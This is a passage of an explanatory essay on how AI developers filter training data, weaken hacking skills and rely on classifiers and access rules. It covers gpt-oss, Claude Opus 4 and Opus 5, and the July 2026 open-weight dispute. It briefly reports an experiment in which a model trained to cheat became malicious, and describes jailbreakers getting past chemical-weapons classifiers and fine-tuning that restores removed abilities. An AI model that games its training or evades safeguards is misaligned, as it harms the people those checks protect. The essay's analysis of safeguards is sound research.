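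Missing context could even encourage misalignment. Another commenter pointed out that models learn how people judge an AI's actions from discussions of AI. If a model without that knowledge happens to cheat during training and is rewarded, it may draw the wrong conclusion about what sort of assistant it is supposed to be.

An Anthropic experiment gives this argument some support. Training a model to cheat made it malicious in other ways, but asking it to cheat during the training prevented this. Anthropic explains that cheating on request no longer implied the assistant was a bad character, and compares it to a child playing a bully in a school play. The experiment changed the instructions, not the pretraining data, so it shows that context matters but not that filtering would cause the problem.

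A developer could give safety researchers an unfiltered model and everyone else a filtered one, as with virology. The researchers would then rely on the model trained on the most information about how AI systems misbehave, so that model would need the closest supervision.

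## What do AI developers do in practice?

For most major releases, AI companies publish a system card or model card that describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. Anthropic's recent cards are well over a hundred pages long, but only a few paragraphs cover the training data. Outsiders therefore know much more about what models can do than about what developers left out of the training data.

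### OpenAI's biosecurity filter

OpenAI has acknowledged filtering weapons-related text for both GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, and gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the gpt-oss model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters. The filtering matters more for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o because users can switch off the other safeguards in gpt-oss.

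As described earlier, gpt-oss still did about as well on OpenAI's biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. The quoted statement doesn't give figures for how much text the filter removed or how many dangerous documents it missed.

Casper and colleagues say that companies' filters are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data was filtered or how much computation the filtering took. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked on Deep Ignorance, told Goldman that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. She rejects the excuse that the datasets are too large for anyone to know what they contain. Deep Ignorance supports her, since a non-profit group managed to search more than 400 million documents.

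OpenAI reported fine-tuning its open-weight model adversarially before release, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so. By that account, neither Meta nor the leading Chinese developers had published such a test of their open models. Without one, even a developer that filters carefully can't say how easily users could restore what it removed. Casper and colleagues describe Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as combining changes to training with content classifiers and acceptable-use rules for their closed models. That description is too general to show whether Google removes any particular knowledge.

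### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections a model needs as its dangerous abilities grow. In 2025, the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

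According to one participant in the online discussion of Wei's post, Anthropic filtered some CBRN material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4 to keep the model below this threshold, but the model was not conclusively below it. Anthropic's own documents clearly support only the second claim. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says that the company could not rule out ASL-3 risks. It also says that Anthropic prepared the training data using "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. That phrase could cover a weapons filter, but it could equally refer to removing spam. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 use the same phrase.

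The card does explain why Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk. In one trial, participants in groups of eight to ten each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and a group that also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower limit, but the groups were so small that each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

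Opus 4 did better on two longer virology tasks, which required it to design sequences and laboratory protocols. It scored 0.83 on one of them, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold.

On 33 questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, while two earlier Claude models each beat them on 18. A difference of one question means little, and Anthropic considered the grading of these questions unreliable. Still, a narrow filter might produce this pattern by removing specialist facts while practical skills improve.

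Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the deployment measures it relied on, including classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls. None of these measures changes the model's knowledge. Three months later, Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiment, which used models they had trained for research.

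Later Claude models are more capable in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, though the company says it is hard to be sure. In the card for Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic may still filter weapons-related text, but it doesn't rely on the filter to keep these models harmless.

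### Weaker hacking skills in Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has been more explicit about limiting hacking ability. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said, "We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's hacking skills more than its other skills. The statement does not describe the method or the size of the effect. Bathgate, who uses the quotation as a title, could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its leading models in this way.

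Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any hacking skill the model has to general improvements. It says much the same about the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

Leaving out specialised training is a weaker step than removing knowledge. A model can learn about attacks from its pretraining data and later be trained to carry them out, for instance by being rewarded each time it breaks into a test system. Anthropic says it left out deliberate training in attacks, which doesn't imply that it removed security texts from the pretraining data. The model may still contain knowledge of how attacks work, and ordinary programming tasks exercise many of the same skills. Anyone able to fine-tune the model could also add the missing training.

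The table shows how Opus 5 compares with other Claude models when their safeguards are off. An exploit is an attack that turns a software flaw into control over a program. In the Firefox test, the model tries to write exploits for flaws in an old version of the browser, with some of its normal defences removed. In OSS-Fuzz, it tries to find and exploit flaws at about 830 points in open-source software. ExploitBench counts how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit the model completes, and CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks.

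| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least partial success | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average steps | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
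| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, and some test settings changed slightly between the two cards.

Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at turning them into finished exploits. It is far better at both than Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. About three months later, Opus 5, a model for general release, had reached much of Mythos Preview's level without deliberate training in hacking, roughly matching it in partial successes and on ExploitBench.

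The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found an even smaller gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks. On one network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On another, which had some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. The institute judged all three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they had access. The simulations had no human defenders, so they don't show how the models would do against a well-run company.

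### What the scores can't show

To measure the effect of leaving out hacking practice, Anthropic would need a twin of Opus 5 that had the practice and was otherwise identical. Comparing it with Mythos 5 mixes several causes:

gap in scores = effect of the omitted training + effect of every other difference between the models

For working Firefox exploits, the gap is 36 percentage points (88.4% versus 52.4%). The omitted training could account for all, a small part, or none of this gap.

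SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit skills as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes the gap partly to this choice. Both accounts are plausible, but according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skills either, yet that model produced many more finished exploits than Opus 5. General ability may therefore explain much of the difference. Opus 5 may be a smaller model, since it costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public model in the Mythos class.

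The evidence on Opus 4.7 is weaker still. It scored well below Mythos Preview, but Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a step change in hacking ability, so an unaltered Opus 4.7 might have trailed it by almost as much. If Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability during the later stages of training, it could make a version without the reduction using fairly little compute, by repeating only those stages on the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning both versions on hacking tasks would then show how quickly the limited one caught up.

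Limiting Opus 5 may have made that product safer, but Anthropic has continued to release models with stronger hacking abilities. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that they have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card.

### Why developers rely on classifiers and access rules

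The Frontier Model Forum states that developers rely more on measures applied after deployment than on unlearning or distillation, which fits what Anthropic has published. Wei's objections to filtering explain part of this preference, and Anthropic's safeguards reports suggest some practical reasons for it.

A developer can measure a classifier's effect directly by testing the same model with the classifier on and off, a matched comparison that is missing for training changes. Anthropic found that its safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success rate from 78.8% to 1.0% in a test of reproducing known software flaws, and to zero on the Firefox test. These results show that the safeguards recognise undisguised hacking tasks, but an attacker would try to disguise the request.

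Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge that tested resistance to such attackers. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The classifiers that Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and had to let more harmless requests through, so they may have been easier to defeat.

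This evidence is relevant to the kind of attack Anthropic worries about most. Its experts expected that a person without specialist training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Such an attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that kept working, which gives the company time to notice and respond. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

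Classifiers also let a company give users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its biological safeguards, and security professionals can apply to have some hacking blocks removed. For Opus 5, Anthropic allowed every user to search source code for flaws, because programmers need to do this to make software secure. It still blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, which attackers are more likely to do because they often lack the source code.

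Removable modules could offer similar flexibility while controlling what the model knows. But GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be". A company with working classifiers has little reason to change an expensive training process for a method tested only on small models.

Classifiers and access rules don't prevent misuse of a model once its weights have been stolen. Anthropic tries to prevent theft, but it designed its ASL-3 security measures to protect against non-state attackers.

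### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on classifiers and access rules. This difference became part of a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American research through distillation.

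Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business of selling access to closed models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post published by the company that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would do little to stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said that open models could pose a higher risk than closed ones.

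Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was particularly worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that there "may be promising methods" for making open models safer, including AE Studio and Anthropic's research on modular training. Modular training could let a developer delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model.

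Amodei's endorsement was cautious, and the small-scale experiments with GRAM don't yet support a stronger one. Anthropic also keeps its leading models closed, so the method would make open models safer only if other developers adopted it. Their models might then be less useful for biology than competitors' models.

Mandatory testing could give developers of open-weight models a reason to remove harmful capabilities. If a model failed a test for biological weapons, its developer couldn't solve the problem by adding a classifier, because users can remove it. The developer would have to change the weights or not release them. For this to work, the testers would need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Amodei argued that testing would also have to be global, with China's agreement, to be effective.

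### What official rules ask for

Anthropic names two sets of rules in describing its legal compliance, and neither requires companies to remove dangerous knowledge. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them choose their safeguards.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a suitable safeguard. Other examples include training a model to refuse requests and monitoring its inputs and outputs. A company that signs the code can therefore meet its commitments without filtering if its other safeguards are adequate.

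Under the code, companies should also make their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For a hosted model, classifiers and access controls may be enough. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model would find it much harder to meet this standard without some form of capability limitation, and would need evidence that a little fine-tuning doesn't restore the removed ability.
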